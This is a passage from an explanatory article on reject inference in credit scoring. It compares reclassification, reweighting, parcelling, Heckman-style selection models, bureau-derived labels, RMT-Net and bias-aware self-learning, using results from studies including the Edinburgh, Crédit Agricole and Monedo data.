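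Real defaults are much rarer, so repayment is the more likely outcome for almost every rejected applicant, and the method labels nearly all of them as good. In group A of the invented example, the approved-only model gives everyone a default risk of 11.1%. Reclassification would therefore count all 280 rejected applicants as repayers and put the group's default rate at 8%, the lowest rate consistent with the data, when the true rate is 20%.

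Joanes's *Reject inference applied to logistic regression for credit scoring* (1993) adapted repeated relabelling to logistic regression and added the costs of wrong decisions. Henley (1995), in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, objected that relabelling only reinforces what the model built on approved applicants already contains. In Joanes's simulated example, the probabilities changed slightly in the first round and not at all after that.

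### Reweighting score bands

In augmentation, also called reweighting, the lender sorts all applicants into bands (often ten) by their score from the model trained only on approved borrowers, and works out what share of each band received loans. It then trains a new model on the approved borrowers, weighting each one by the inverse of their band's share, so it does not guess any outcomes. If 50 of the 200 applicants in a band got loans, each of the 50 counts four times. According to Henley, the Fair Isaac company developed the method for its scoring systems.

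The weights give the approved borrowers the same mix of scores as the applicant population, which matters only if the logistic form is wrong. In the example with missed payments, suppose the lender had approved all the other applicants but only one in ten of those with two missed payments. Counting each approved borrower with two missed payments ten times would give the same compromise as training on every applicant. If the form is right, a model trained only on approved borrowers already estimates the right coefficients, and the weights only add noise.

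Reweighting needs MAR and overlap, and Henley argued that lenders rarely have both. If the new model keeps every feature of an old scorecard with a strict cut-off, there are no accepted applicants comparable to the rejected ones to reweight. If it drops some of those features, the outcomes may be MNAR, and reweighting carries the error into the new model. At Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, overlap fails because the lender never finances people without jobs.

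### Parcelling

Parcelling is the only one of the five methods that tries to deal with outcomes missing not at random (MNAR). The lender again sorts applicants into score bands, but it assumes that rejected applicants in a band are riskier than approved ones by a factor that it chooses:

P(Y = 1 | band, R = 0) = ε × P(Y = 1 | band, R = 1)

Parcelling then assigns outcomes to rejected applicants at this higher rate, either by drawing random labels, as Viennet and colleagues describe, or by using fractional outcomes, and trains the model on all applicants. With fractional outcomes and ε equal to one in every band, parcelling becomes fuzzy augmentation and has no effect.

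The factor ε, which practitioners call a prudence factor, represents what the lender's staff knew about applicants beyond what its files record. Ehrhardt and colleagues used 1.15 for every band in their simulations and describe this as common practice at the lender. For group A in the invented example, 1.15 gives an overall default rate of 11.6%. Reaching the true 20% would take a factor of 3.86, which the lender could not work out from its records. The method can therefore give the right answer only if the modeller already knows roughly how much riskier the rejected applicants are.

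Parcelling is still in use. Experian's *A Unique Approach to Reject Inference Design* (2018, updated July 2026) describes parcelling models built on credit bureau data as a common method.

### Tests on simulated applicants and on the lender's loans

Some studies use the method under test to fill in rejected applicants' outcomes, then report its accuracy on those filled-in outcomes. Ehrhardt and colleagues call this deceptive. They instead simulated rejections among people whose outcomes they knew, by raising the approval cut-off in steps and hiding the outcomes of everyone below it. They then measured the Gini index of each method's model on a separate test set.

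Ehrhardt and colleagues trained each model on 20 sets of 10,000 simulated applicants and tested it on 100,000 more. Approval depended only on recorded features, so the outcomes were missing at random (MAR). When logistic regression had the right form, reclassification did about as well as the approved-only model, while augmentation and parcelling did significantly worse as the cut-off rose. When the form was wrong, the approved-only model was still the best of the logistic models, reclassification was close, and the other two were far behind. Augmentation reweights approved applicants to correct for a model of the wrong form, but the strict cut-off left no overlap between approved and rejected applicants. In their concluding remarks, Ehrhardt and colleagues call augmentation "promising" when the form is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of the result.

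They also tried a generative model, which describes how features are distributed among repayers and among defaulters. It can learn from a rejected applicant's features without knowing the outcome, by estimating which of the two distributions the applicant fits better. In simulations, it beat a logistic regression trained only on approved applicants at high cut-offs, even when the logistic form was right, but the simulated features followed the bell-shaped distributions that the generative model assumed.

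For the test on real loans, the researchers used three of the lender's portfolios, with about 200,000 loans made through a consumer electronics partner, 30,000 through a sports company and 30,000 from the lender's website. Between 2% and 6% of the borrowers were classed as bad. The models used the same features as the lender's existing scorecards, which kept the simulated rejections as close to MAR as possible. The researchers trained each model on 80% of a portfolio and tested it on the other 20%, repeating this five times with a different 20% held out each time.

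All the logistic methods have the same Gini when no rejections are simulated. As the cut-off rises, their Ginis stay close and then fall together. Ehrhardt and colleagues stop the curves at an acceptance rate of about 50%, because lower rates leave too few bad borrowers to train a model. *Reject Inference*, a post based on Ehrhardt's thesis, reports no statistically significant differences between the methods. The generative model was slightly worse than logistic regression at low cut-offs and looked promising at high ones. This last result is tentative, because in 2019 Ehrhardt and colleagues had found such a model worse at every acceptance rate on two of the lender's portfolios.

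The electronics loans test the methods better than the website loans do. The chart for the website loans runs only from a Gini of 0.04 to 0.14 (an AUC of 0.52 to 0.57), and differences between methods are hard to see when a model ranks borrowers barely better than chance. The chart for the electronics loans runs from 0.25 to 0.6, and the sample is much larger. No method clearly did best there either, which is better evidence that the methods perform similarly.

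Viennet and colleagues had similarly found the methods practically equivalent to using no reject inference. They used data on about 6,000 clients of an unnamed lender and treated 5% of them as rejected, but warned that their sample was too small to show much.

These tests put parcelling at a disadvantage. It assumes hidden reasons for rejection, which could only do harm here because the simulated rejections came from a score computed on recorded features. The results are good evidence that reject inference is unnecessary where lenders reject applicants by score, but much weaker evidence about lenders whose staff often override the score.

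Ehrhardt and colleagues recommend training only on financed loans, unless the lender has substantial information about how rejected applicants would have repaid or, under MNAR, about how approval worked. They consider it perfect in theory, but too expensive, to approve everyone in a control group. They also suggest running several models at once and gradually sending more applications to the best one, though this means extra work for modellers, IT staff and auditors.

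### Why the rejected applicants' files are not enough

The results fit Hand and Henley's (1993) conclusion in *Can reject inference ever work?* that the distribution of rejected applicants' features cannot help with reject inference without additional assumptions.

The reason lies in how a model learns. Logistic regression picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. A borrower who defaulted contributes a probability of p(X; β), and one who repaid contributes 1 − p(X; β). For a rejected applicant, the lender observed neither outcome, so the contribution is the sum of the two:

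p(X; β) + (1 − p(X; β)) = 1

This equals one whatever the coefficients are, so a rejected applicant's file gives no reason to prefer one set over another. Under MNAR, the contribution does depend on β:

p(X; β) × P(R = 0 | X, Y = 1) + (1 − p(X; β)) × P(R = 0 | X, Y = 0)

But it also contains the chances of rejection for would-be defaulters and would-be repayers, which the modeller has to supply. Chen and Åstebro (2005) build the approval process into the model to obtain them, and selection models do so by estimating equations for approval and default together.

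The argument assumes that the model has the right form. If it doesn't, the rejected applicants' files are useful because they show how common each kind of applicant is, which reweighting relies on. A lender can also add assumptions about how the data are distributed, as in the generative model. Henley, in a thesis supervised by Hand, accepts both points but doubts that the assumptions are usually reasonable.

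Henley could also measure how much a perfect method would gain, because a large British mail-order company gave him a sample in which the outcomes of rejected applicants were known. He trained some models on everyone and others on only the applicants whom an older scorecard ranked highest, then used each model to accept 70% of a new set of applicants. Of these applicants, 31.3% were bad.

| Training data | Bad payers among the 70% accepted |
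|---|---|
| All applicants | 19.69% |
| Top 70% under the older scorecard | 20.23% |
| Top 50% under the older scorecard | 21.08% |

Reject inference could therefore have gained at most 0.5 to 1.5 points. Henley thought this worth pursuing, since small cuts in bad debt save a large lender a lot of money. When he gave the older scorecard only 12 features, the loss from training only on approved applicants shrank to 0.08 points and was not statistically significant. This loss is largest when the old decisions were good, because good decisions remove more of the bad payers from the new model's training data.

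His figures for county court judgments show how this distorts a single feature. Applicants with a judgment in the past 26 weeks had 4.3 times the odds of being bad compared with those who had none, but among approved applicants the ratio was only 2.8. The company had approved about 17% of the people with a recent judgment, presumably those with other points in their favour. Approval cut the odds of being bad to 0.36 of their true value for people with a recent judgment and to 0.56 for people with none, which are the values of the ratio h from the invented example. A model that used only this feature and was trained on approved applicants would therefore greatly underestimate the extra risk associated with a recent judgment.

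### Outcomes borrowed from credit bureaus

Practitioners accept much of this argument but reply that the missing information exists elsewhere. A rejected applicant may get a loan from another lender, and a credit bureau will then record whether they repay it. Gayler (2017), who worked for the bureau Veda Advantage, agrees in *A case study of reject inference* that methods using only a lender's own records should not work in principle, although many people consider them good enough in practice. The case study includes outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants, and it shows that extrapolating from accepted applicants can be very misleading. Henley had similarly proposed using events after the application, such as a later court judgment over another debt, to estimate who would have defaulted.

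Three analysts at Experian tested the idea on about 30,000 applications for personal loans and 100,000 for credit cards, all from 2009. Etimova, Gregory and Marcheva (2013), in *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*, looked up each rejected applicant's bureau record for three months either side of the application:

- Between 10% and 15% had opened an account elsewhere and kept up with it over the next year, so they counted as good.
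- Another 1% to 2% had opened an account and fallen seriously behind, so they counted as bad.
- Between 33% and 44% had applied elsewhere but opened no account, and they also counted as bad.
- The remaining 45% to 50% had done neither and got no label.

Most of the "bad" labels therefore reflect another lender's refusal, not a missed payment. Among rejected applicants who got credit elsewhere, between 6% and 17% went bad. Counting those who got none as bad raises the figure to roughly 70% or 80%. The analysts ask whether this rule is too harsh.

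They compared the resulting model with several others. They use "extrapolation" to mean adjusting rejected applicants' predicted risks by hand, much as in parcelling. Outcome scoring infers repayment from a general credit score taken at the end of the period. To make the test fair, they hid the outcomes of the 5% to 10% of accepted applicants just above the cut-off and treated these applicants as rejected. The table gives Gini indexes, multiplied by 100, for these marginal borrowers and for the rejected applicants with bureau labels.

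| Method | Loans: marginal borrowers | Loans: rejected | Cards: marginal borrowers | Cards: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-only | 23 | 43 | 33 | 39 |
| Reweighting | 22 | 41 | 25 | 41 |
| Reclassification | 22 | 43 | 31 | 39 |
| Outcome scoring | 22 | 44 | 18 | 37 |
| Extrapolation | 27 | 42 | 34 | 41 |
| Bureau outcomes | 33 | 46 | 26 | 50 |

The bureau model performs better on rejected applicants in both portfolios, but it was trained on the same kind of label used to test it. The marginal borrowers give a better test because their actual outcomes are known. On these borrowers, training on bureau outcomes improved the model considerably for loans and made it worse for cards. Counts of accepted bad borrowers have the same problem. When both models were set to accept about 40,100 good card applicants, the bureau model accepted 3,782 bad ones and the approved-only model 5,101.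 But among applicants whose repayment the lender had observed, the bureau model accepted more bad borrowers, 1,029 against 815.

Using repayment records from other lenders also reintroduces the selection problem, because rejected applicants have such records only if another lender approved them, perhaps for reasons that appear in neither lender's files. Those loans may have had different amounts and interest rates, which can affect whether people repay.

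Buying such data is also unrealistic for some institutions, according to *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), and Ehrhardt and colleagues say that the bureau option does not apply in France.

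## A lender that approved nearly everyone: can selection models recover the truth?

A lender can find out how applicants it would normally reject would repay by lending to them anyway. One British credit supplier did this occasionally, absorbing the losses to get data with no missing outcomes. Three studies from the University of Edinburgh use its records of 12,208 people who applied in 1997. Banasik, Crook and Thomas (2003), in *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models*, tried a selection model, which estimates one equation for approval and another for default. Crook and Banasik (2004), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, tried reweighting and reclassification. Banasik and Crook (2007) combined the selection model with reweighting.

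### An approval rule added afterwards

The supplier also recorded the decision it would normally have made on each applicant. An existing scorecard produced these decisions without overrides, and it would have approved about two-thirds of applicants. Nearly 30% of those went bad, which again means debt recovery within 12 months. On these figures, close to half of the applicants it would have rejected also went bad.

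Crook and Banasik trained one model on 5,413 applicants whom the supplier would have approved and another on 8,139 drawn from all applicants, then tested both on 4,069 others. The AUC was 0.782 for the first model and 0.784 for the second, so knowing the outcomes of applicants who would normally be rejected barely improved prediction. Banasik and Crook suggest that the normally approved applicants already included enough bad payers to train a model. Most lenders approve far fewer bad payers, so the result may not apply to them.

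To imitate stricter lenders, the researchers made up an approval rule. They trained a default model on the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to score the 9,668 from England and Wales, and sorted these into five bands of nearly equal size. The share who went bad rose from 10.8% in the best band to 55.1% in the worst. The Scottish model stands in for an old scorecard, which a lender always builds on different people from those it later scores. A lender that approves only the best band accepts about 20% of applicants, one that approves the best two accepts about 40%, and so on. The researchers kept a third of every band for testing and, for each of these lenders, trained a new model on the other two-thirds of the applicants it approved.

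| Share approved | Bad payers among approved | AUC, tested on approved | AUC, tested on everyone | Correct, everyone | Correct, everyone, with the right cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.8% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| 40% | 15.1% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| 80% | 28.0% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 33.4% | 0.805 | 0.805 | 73.7% | 73.5% |

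The last two columns give the percentage of applicants the model correctly classified as good or bad payers, which requires a cut-off. The researchers normally set the cut-off so that the predicted number of bad payers matched the actual number among the training borrowers. That cut-off is far too lenient for the strictest lender, because about 11% of its borrowers go bad, whereas a third of all applicants would. For the last column, the researchers instead matched the number of bad payers among all applicants.

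The strictest lender would gain 3.5 percentage points of accuracy from knowing every applicant's outcome, and a lender that approves 80% would gain 1.2. The 3.5-point gain is substantial, since approving everyone would be right 66.6% of the time. But 2.4 of those points come from the cut-off alone, which the lender can set if it knows the overall share of applicants who would go bad. A lender that sets its cut-off by profit, for example by accepting anyone with a predicted risk below 15%, would not need even that figure if its predicted risks were accurate.

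Testing only on approved borrowers made models look much better than they were. The strictest lender would have measured an AUC of 0.865 for a model whose AUC on everyone was 0.782, and an accuracy of 89.3% when the true figure was 70.2%. Crook and Banasik call this gap the "accept analysis delusion", and it grew steadily as the lender became stricter.

Reclassification changed accuracy by less than half a point. Reweighting cut the strictest lender's AUC to about 0.74, because 167 approved applicants with low scores had to represent 5,157 rejected ones.

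### Two equations with linked errors

Selection models try to correct for what the approval decision reveals about default. The economist James Heckman published the standard version in 1979, for outcomes measured on a scale, such as wages. Let Z be the features that affected approval and X the features that predict default. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model is

R = 1 if Z·γ + u > 0

Y = 1 if X·β + e > 0, seen only when R = 1

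The error u represents everything outside Z that affected the approval decision, and e represents everything outside X that affects default. The model assumes that both errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with correlation ρ.

In Heckman's original version, approved people have an average error in the outcome equation proportional to

ρ × φ(Z·γ) / Φ(Z·γ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to its left. The ratio is large for people who were unlikely to be approved and close to zero for those who were almost certain to be. An analyst can therefore estimate the approval equation on all applicants, work out the ratio for each approved one, and add it to the outcome regression as an extra feature. Its coefficient absorbs the effect of selection.

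A default is a yes-or-no outcome, so lenders need a different calculation, the bivariate probit with sample selection. (A probit is a close relative of logistic regression that uses the bell curve.) The default rate among approved borrowers is

P(Y = 1 | X, Z, R = 1) = Φ₂(X·β, Z·γ; ρ) / Φ(Z·γ)

where Φ₂ is the two-variable version of Φ. A computer chooses β, γ and ρ together to make the records as probable as possible, with each applicant counting as a rejection, a default or a repayment. Boyes, Hoffman and Low (1989), in *An econometric analysis of the bank credit scoring problem*, were early users of this approach on loans.

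The correlation ρ measures how much approval depended on private knowledge about repayment. An alarming phone call that leads an operator to reject someone lowers u and raises e, which makes ρ negative. If overrides are unrelated to repayment, ρ is zero and the outcomes are missing at random (MAR). Suppose 20% of a set of applicants with identical features would default if given loans, and a lender approves half of the set. If ρ is −0.5, 8.7% of the approved applicants default, and 31.3% of the rejected ones would have.

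Some early studies of loans found the opposite sign. Feelders, of Utrecht University, lists three in a set of slides. He codes a good loan as 1, so his negative correlations mean that approved borrowers were riskier than rejected applicants with the same recorded features. This pattern could be real, since a lender may knowingly accept risky customers who pay more interest. Boyes and colleagues argued for judging applicants by expected earnings instead of default risk alone. The pattern could also come from the model, which Feelders describes as highly sensitive.

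### Where the estimate of ρ comes from

Nobody observes u or e, so the analyst needs another way to learn how they are related. The best way is to use a feature that affects approval but not default. Economists call the assumption that a feature has this property an exclusion restriction.

Suppose applicants with identical features go to whichever of two branches is nearer, and one branch approves 90% of them and the other 50%. If staff reject applicants at random, approved borrowers will default at the same rate at both branches. If ρ is −0.5 and the true default rate is 20%, then 16.5% of borrowers default at the lenient branch and 8.7% at the strict one. An analyst can calculate both ρ and the 20% from the two branches' approval and default rates. This fails if the branch itself affects repayment, for instance because the strict one also pursues late payers harder.

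Without the two branches, the model cannot determine ρ. In group A of the invented example, the lender approved 72% of applicants, and 11.1% of its borrowers defaulted. The model has three unknowns (a baseline for approval, a baseline for default, and ρ) and only two figures to fit, so every value of ρ fits equally well. A ρ of zero implies that 11.1% of all applicants would default, and a ρ of about −0.58 implies the true 20%. As ρ runs from 1 to −1, the implied rate runs from 8% to 36%. These limits are exactly Manski's bounds, so assuming normal errors does not narrow the range.

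One recorded yes-or-no feature shared by both equations does not fix this. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) proves this for a related family of models and notes that the same failure occurs in Heckman's. Features that vary continuously, such as income, let Heckman's model produce an estimate, but only through the shape of the bell curve. If X and Z are the same, only a slight bend in the correction term separates the effect of selection from the ordinary effect of income. If default risk bends with income in the same way, the model will confuse the two effects.

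*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) warns that both of Heckman's estimators can perform poorly without an excluded feature. An analyst who has no excluded feature and also drops the normality assumption is generally left with a range of possible answers, according to work by Honoré and Hu described in *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024). Both papers propose ways to get a single answer, but only by replacing the old assumptions with new ones. The 2024 paper restricts the form of the approval equation. Bücker similarly says of a correction he helped develop for a German bank's loans that the data "do not identify what it corrects for".

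### What the selection model gained

The Edinburgh researchers had written the approval rule, so they could supply excluded features. Four features, including the time since an applicant's last county court judgment, were in the rule but not in the new default model. The selection model had achieved a small part of the available gain in 2003, but it achieved none in 2007 with a slightly revised design. The 2007 model's AUC on all applicants was always within 0.0002 of an ordinary probit's. Its accuracy was 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the probit's for the two strictest lenders and practically the same for the others. The estimates of ρ lay between −0.10 and −0.01, and none differed significantly from zero.

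Adding reweighting made the results worse. For the strictest lender, the estimate of ρ went from −0.03 to −0.99 and became statistically significant. Accuracy on all applicants fell to 56.8%, almost ten points below the accuracy of approving everyone. The applicants, their features and the approval rule were the same as before, so an analyst who trusted the significance test would have seen strong evidence of private knowledge when there was hardly any such knowledge.

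There was hardly any selection on unrecorded information because a score had made all the decisions. The approval equation classified between 84% and 95% of cases correctly, and it missed the rest only because the researchers had coded the features differently when they sorted applicants into bands. Banasik and Crook call this mismatch "an ideal simulation of arbitrary overrides", but arbitrary overrides carry no information about repayment and so leave the outcomes missing at random (MAR). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the selection model does little harm when there is nothing to correct, but it doesn't show how the model performs for lenders whose staff know things that the files leave out.

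Banasik and Crook's analysis supports this reading. They conclude that a selection model can help only when something missing from both the approval equation and the default model influenced the approval decision and predicts default. A selection model therefore cannot help in the earlier case of the bank that always followed its rule on county court judgments. Dropping the judgments from the default model makes the outcomes missing not at random (MNAR), but the approval equation has no error for the default error to correlate with.

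### Default rates supplied from outside

Chen and Åstebro took a different route, in which the analyst estimates the rejected applicants' default rates separately and gives them to the model. Chen and Åstebro (2005), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, add a term to the logistic regression's log-likelihood for each rejected applicant:

λ × log p(X; β) + (1 − λ) × log(1 − p(X; β))

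They describe λ as the probability of missingness, but the value they use is an estimated default rate for the applicant's score band. Each rejected applicant therefore gets a fractional outcome, much as in parcelling.

Their earlier method, which Chen and Åstebro (2003), in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference*, adapted from work on incomplete surveys and databases, starts from the same bounds as Manski's, worked out for each score band. The analyst then "collapses" the interval to a single point:

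estimated rate = λ × highest + (1 − λ) × lowest

and draws a random default or repayment for each rejected applicant at that rate. With a strict cut-off, a rejected band has no observed outcomes, so (under the flat prior that Chen and Åstebro chose) the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the estimated rate is simply λ. Both methods therefore depend on the same number. To get it, Chen and Åstebro fitted a straight line to the default rates of the approved score bands and extended it into the rejected ones.

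Chen and Åstebro tested the methods on two US surveys of small businesses, in which "default" meant falling at least 60 days behind on a business obligation in the past three years. The 1993 survey had 4,589 usable firms, of which 20% had defaulted, and the 1998 survey had 2,805, of which 17.6% had. They built a credit score on all the 1993 firms, used it to reject firms from both surveys, and hid the rejected firms' outcomes. They then used each model to choose which firms to accept, at an acceptance rate equal to the share of firms that had not defaulted. The table gives the percentage of accepted firms that had defaulted.

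| Model | 1993, 20% rejected | 1993, 38.5% rejected | 1998, 17.6% rejected | 1998, 33.3% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes known | 14.2 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Approved-only | 14.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Selection model | 14.3 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Bound and collapse | 14.5 | 14.6 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Likelihood | 14.3 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

On the 1993 firms with heavy rejection, both of Chen and Åstebro's methods recovered most of what the approved-only model lost, and the selection model did worst. They attribute the gain to handling MNAR outcomes. But a score computed from recorded features determined which firms were rejected, so the missing outcomes are MAR if the new model uses the same features.

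A more likely explanation is that information leaked from the rejected firms. The score was built from the outcomes of all 4,589 firms, including those it was then used to reject. When Chen and Åstebro assigned higher default rates to firms with worse scores, they passed some of that information to the new model. This would also explain why the method worked even though its default rates were too low. For firms scoring 441 to 480, for example, the extended line gave a default rate of 37.9%, but the actual rate was 54.3%.

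The 1998 firms provide a fairer test because their outcomes were not used to build the score. On these firms, the approved-only model performed as well as or better than every correction. Chen and Åstebro call this test inconclusive because many of the features that predicted trouble in 1993 no longer did so in 1998, and they suggest that some of the outcomes were MAR. They again report gains under MNAR in *Bound and collapse Bayesian reject inference for credit scoring* (2011), a published version of the earlier method, but they acknowledge that no theory determines which model or data the analyst should use for the supplied rates.

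### RMT-Net and later neural networks

Neural networks have since revived the idea of modelling approval and default together. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *RMT-Net*, train one network to predict whether the lender rejected an applicant and another to predict default. A gate links them. If p is the predicted probability of rejection, the gate's value is

g = σ(a × p + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets a and b. Each hidden layer of the default network adds g times the matching layer of the rejection network to its own signal. In the trained networks, g rose with p, so the more certain a rejection was, the more the default prediction depended on what the other network had learned about rejections.

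The justification for RMT-Net is a theorem that if rejected applicants default more often than approved ones, rejection and default are positively correlated. This is true but weak, because it concerns applicants as a whole. The correlation would exist even if approval revealed nothing about default beyond what the recorded features show. Unlike a selection model, RMT-Net has no ρ to represent private knowledge.

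To test RMT-Net on rejected applicants, Liu and colleagues used two public loan datasets in which every outcome was known. They trained a logistic regression on a random third of the borrowers and used it to reject the riskiest three-quarters of the rest. Across four versions of the data, the average AUC was 0.709 for RMT-Net, 0.673 for the next-best method and 0.611 for a logistic regression trained only on approved borrowers. On Lending Club data, where they could test only on approved borrowers, the gap was smaller, with an AUC of 0.614 for RMT-Net and 0.607 for logistic regression.

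These are the largest gains of any method here, but this test has a leak similar to the one from the 1993 survey firms. The model that rejected borrowers had learned from a random third of them, risky ones included. A network that learns to predict those rejections partly copies a default model trained on unselected people, and few real lenders have such a model. Liu and colleagues do not compare RMT-Net with the rejecting model, so it is unclear whether RMT-Net improves on it.

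The design learns partly from the lender's old decisions, so it could also bring back the "bias in, bias out" that Rambachan and Roth describe, unless the approved borrowers' records corrected that bias.

An extension, RMT-Net++, has a separate rejection network for each lending policy a lender has used. On data with several policies, it raised the average AUC from 0.670 to 0.680. *Towards a Better Microcredit Decision* (2022) also uses linked prediction tasks, drawing on research into recommender systems. Those systems face a similar problem because they predict purchases that can happen only after a customer clicks. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) found that reject inference methods, including its own, generally lose some AUC in exchange for better results on measures designed for reject inference.

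### How far the gains justify the assumptions

For lenders that decide by score and keep the features behind it, these studies, like the tests at Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, give little reason to use any of the corrections. The methods that did better had indirect access to outcomes that a real lender would not have seen.

Selection models are designed for lenders whose staff often override the score, so these lenders have a better reason to try one. But they need something like the two branches, a source of variation in approval that does not affect repayment, and they have to use their knowledge of the business to justify assuming it has no such effect. A significant estimate of ρ is not enough, because reweighting easily produced one. Banasik and Crook add that such a lender usually could not tell whether the correction had helped.

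Crook and Banasik conclude that lenders should concentrate on estimating the share of all applicants who would go bad. Estimating this share takes far less data than building a new model. If a lender approved 1,000 applicants at random and about a third went bad, it would know the overall rate to within roughly three percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues, who tested on randomly approved loans, also doubt that removing all sampling bias is the best strategy in credit scoring.

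## Monedo: testing credit models on loans approved at random

Monedo, an online lender based in Germany, made small consumer loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. It approved 1,967 applicants at random, without using its scorecard, to see how the people it would normally reject would repay. Kozodoi and colleagues, several of whom worked for Monedo, tested credit models on these loans.

Their data also include 57,626 applications that Monedo scored, approving 39,579 and rejecting 18,047. Each application has 2,409 features. More than half describe transactions in the applicant's bank account, and others record the device the applicant used or how long they took to fill in the form. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Of the loans approved by score, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Given the size of the random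 sample, the estimated bad rate among all applicants is between about 64% and 68%.

The 18,047 rejections are probably only some of those Monedo made. If the scored applicants were the same mix of people as the random sample, 125% of the rejected ones would have to be bad for the overall rate to reach 66%, which is impossible. Kozodoi and colleagues mention that Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. At those approval rates, between 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have been bad.

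### Bias-aware self-learning

Ordinary self-learning works like repeated reclassification, but in each round the lender labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes the model predicts most confidently. A model can be confidently wrong about people unlike anyone in its training data, and each round then builds on the errors of the last. Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version, which they call bias-aware self-learning. (The published article, which appeared in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in July 2025, calls it "self-labeling".) It has four steps:

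1. The lender filters the rejected applicants with an isolation forest, an algorithm that counts how many random splits of the data it takes to separate one case from the rest. Trained on approved borrowers, it shows which rejected applicants are least like them, and the lender drops these. The lender can also drop the most similar ones, who would add little information.
2. A logistic regression trained on approved borrowers scores a random 30% of the remaining rejected applicants. The lender labels the safest 1% of these as good and the riskiest 2% as bad, and leaves the others unlabelled.
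3. The lender adds the newly labelled people to the training data and trains a more powerful model, gradient-boosted trees, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. The lender tests this model and returns to step 2, stopping when the test result no longer improves or after five rounds.

Kozodoi and colleagues chose these percentages for Monedo, where the first round would label only about 160 people. In their simulations, the best versions of the method labelled between 3% and 9% of rejected applicants. Labelling every rejected applicant made the training data resemble the applicant population much more closely, but the harm from wrong labels outweighed this benefit.

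The method uses two kinds of model because they behave differently outside the training data. If risk rises with debt among approved borrowers, a logistic regression continues the trend for people with more debt than any of them. Decision trees give those people the same prediction as the approved borrowers with the most debt. Training the trees on the logistic regression's labels passes its trend on to them, so any gain depends on the trend continuing among rejected applicants. Hand and Henley argued that reject inference always needs an added assumption of this kind.

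### How the training methods compared

Kozodoi and colleagues trained ten models on the scored applications and tested them on the random loans. The table gives three of their measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for bad, 0 for good), so lower is better. The bad rate is the share of bad loans among the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%. The average rank also includes a version of the AUC that focuses on strict approval policies.

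| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Brier score | Bad rate among accepted | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label all as bad | 0.6676 | 0.2347 | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| Autoencoder | 0.7304 | 0.2161 | 30.6% | 8.77 |
| Selection model (bivariate probit) | 0.7444 | 0.2124 | 30.2% | 8.53 |
| Labels from bureau ratings | 0.7978 | 0.1860 | 25.1% | 5.69 |
| Reclassification | 0.8033 | 0.1830 | 24.6% | 4.84 |
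| Ignore them | 0.7984 | 0.1819 | 23.9% | 4.12 |
| Selection model (two-step, with trees) | 0.8034 | 0.1828 | 23.8% | 4.03 |
| Reweighting | 0.8040 | 0.1840 | 23.5% | 3.91 |
| Parcelling | 0.8038 | 0.1804 | 24.0% | 3.83 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.8166 | 0.1761 | 22.1% | 1.72 |

The autoencoder is a neural network that re-encodes the features so that approved borrowers look more like the whole set of applicants. It lost too much information.

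A modified form of self-learning did best on every measure. A lender using it would make about 18 fewer bad loans in every 1,000 than one that ignored rejected applicants. The other methods did about as well as ignoring them, or worse. Most of the improvement in the bad rate over ordinary self-learning came from filtering the rejected applicants and labelling more of them bad than good. The filter alone cut the bad rate from 23.9% to 23.1%, although the version chosen for Monedo removed only the 1% of rejected applicants who least resembled the approved ones.

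These differences are less certain than the paper's statistics imply. Kozodoi and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.001 for the AUC, based on 100 test results for each method. Those results come from testing four versions of each model on 25 resamples of the same 1,967 loans, and resampling adds no new borrowers. By a standard formula, the standard error of a single AUC on that many loans is about 0.01. Comparisons between models are more precise than this because all the models were tested on the same borrowers, but the significance tests still treat the resamples as independent evidence.

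The bivariate probit's poor result is also weak evidence about selection models. It used 65 features and assumed linear effects, while most of the other methods used trees and all 2,409 features. When Kozodoi and colleagues replaced the probit for default with trees and kept the probit for approval, the AUC rose from 0.7418 to 0.8034. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary probit without a correction, so it can't isolate the correction's effect.

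Parcelling performed reasonably well with a prudence factor of one; Kozodoi and colleagues also tried two and three. A factor of one adds no extra risk for rejected applicants, which fits outcomes that are missing at random (MAR). MAR is plausible here because Monedo's approvals were fully automated.

Other lenders may not gain as much from self-learning. In the simulations, it improved models only when the lender approved fewer than about 20% of applicants, and helped most when 2% to 5% of the approved borrowers were bad. Monedo approved a larger share of applicants, and a far larger share of its loans went bad. On the real loans, the gains were small when the models had few features and largest when they had more than 2,000.

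### Why testing suffers more than training

Under MAR, approved loans can be good enough for training a model but misleading for testing it, because measures such as the AUC depend on the mix of applicants, and approval changes that mix.

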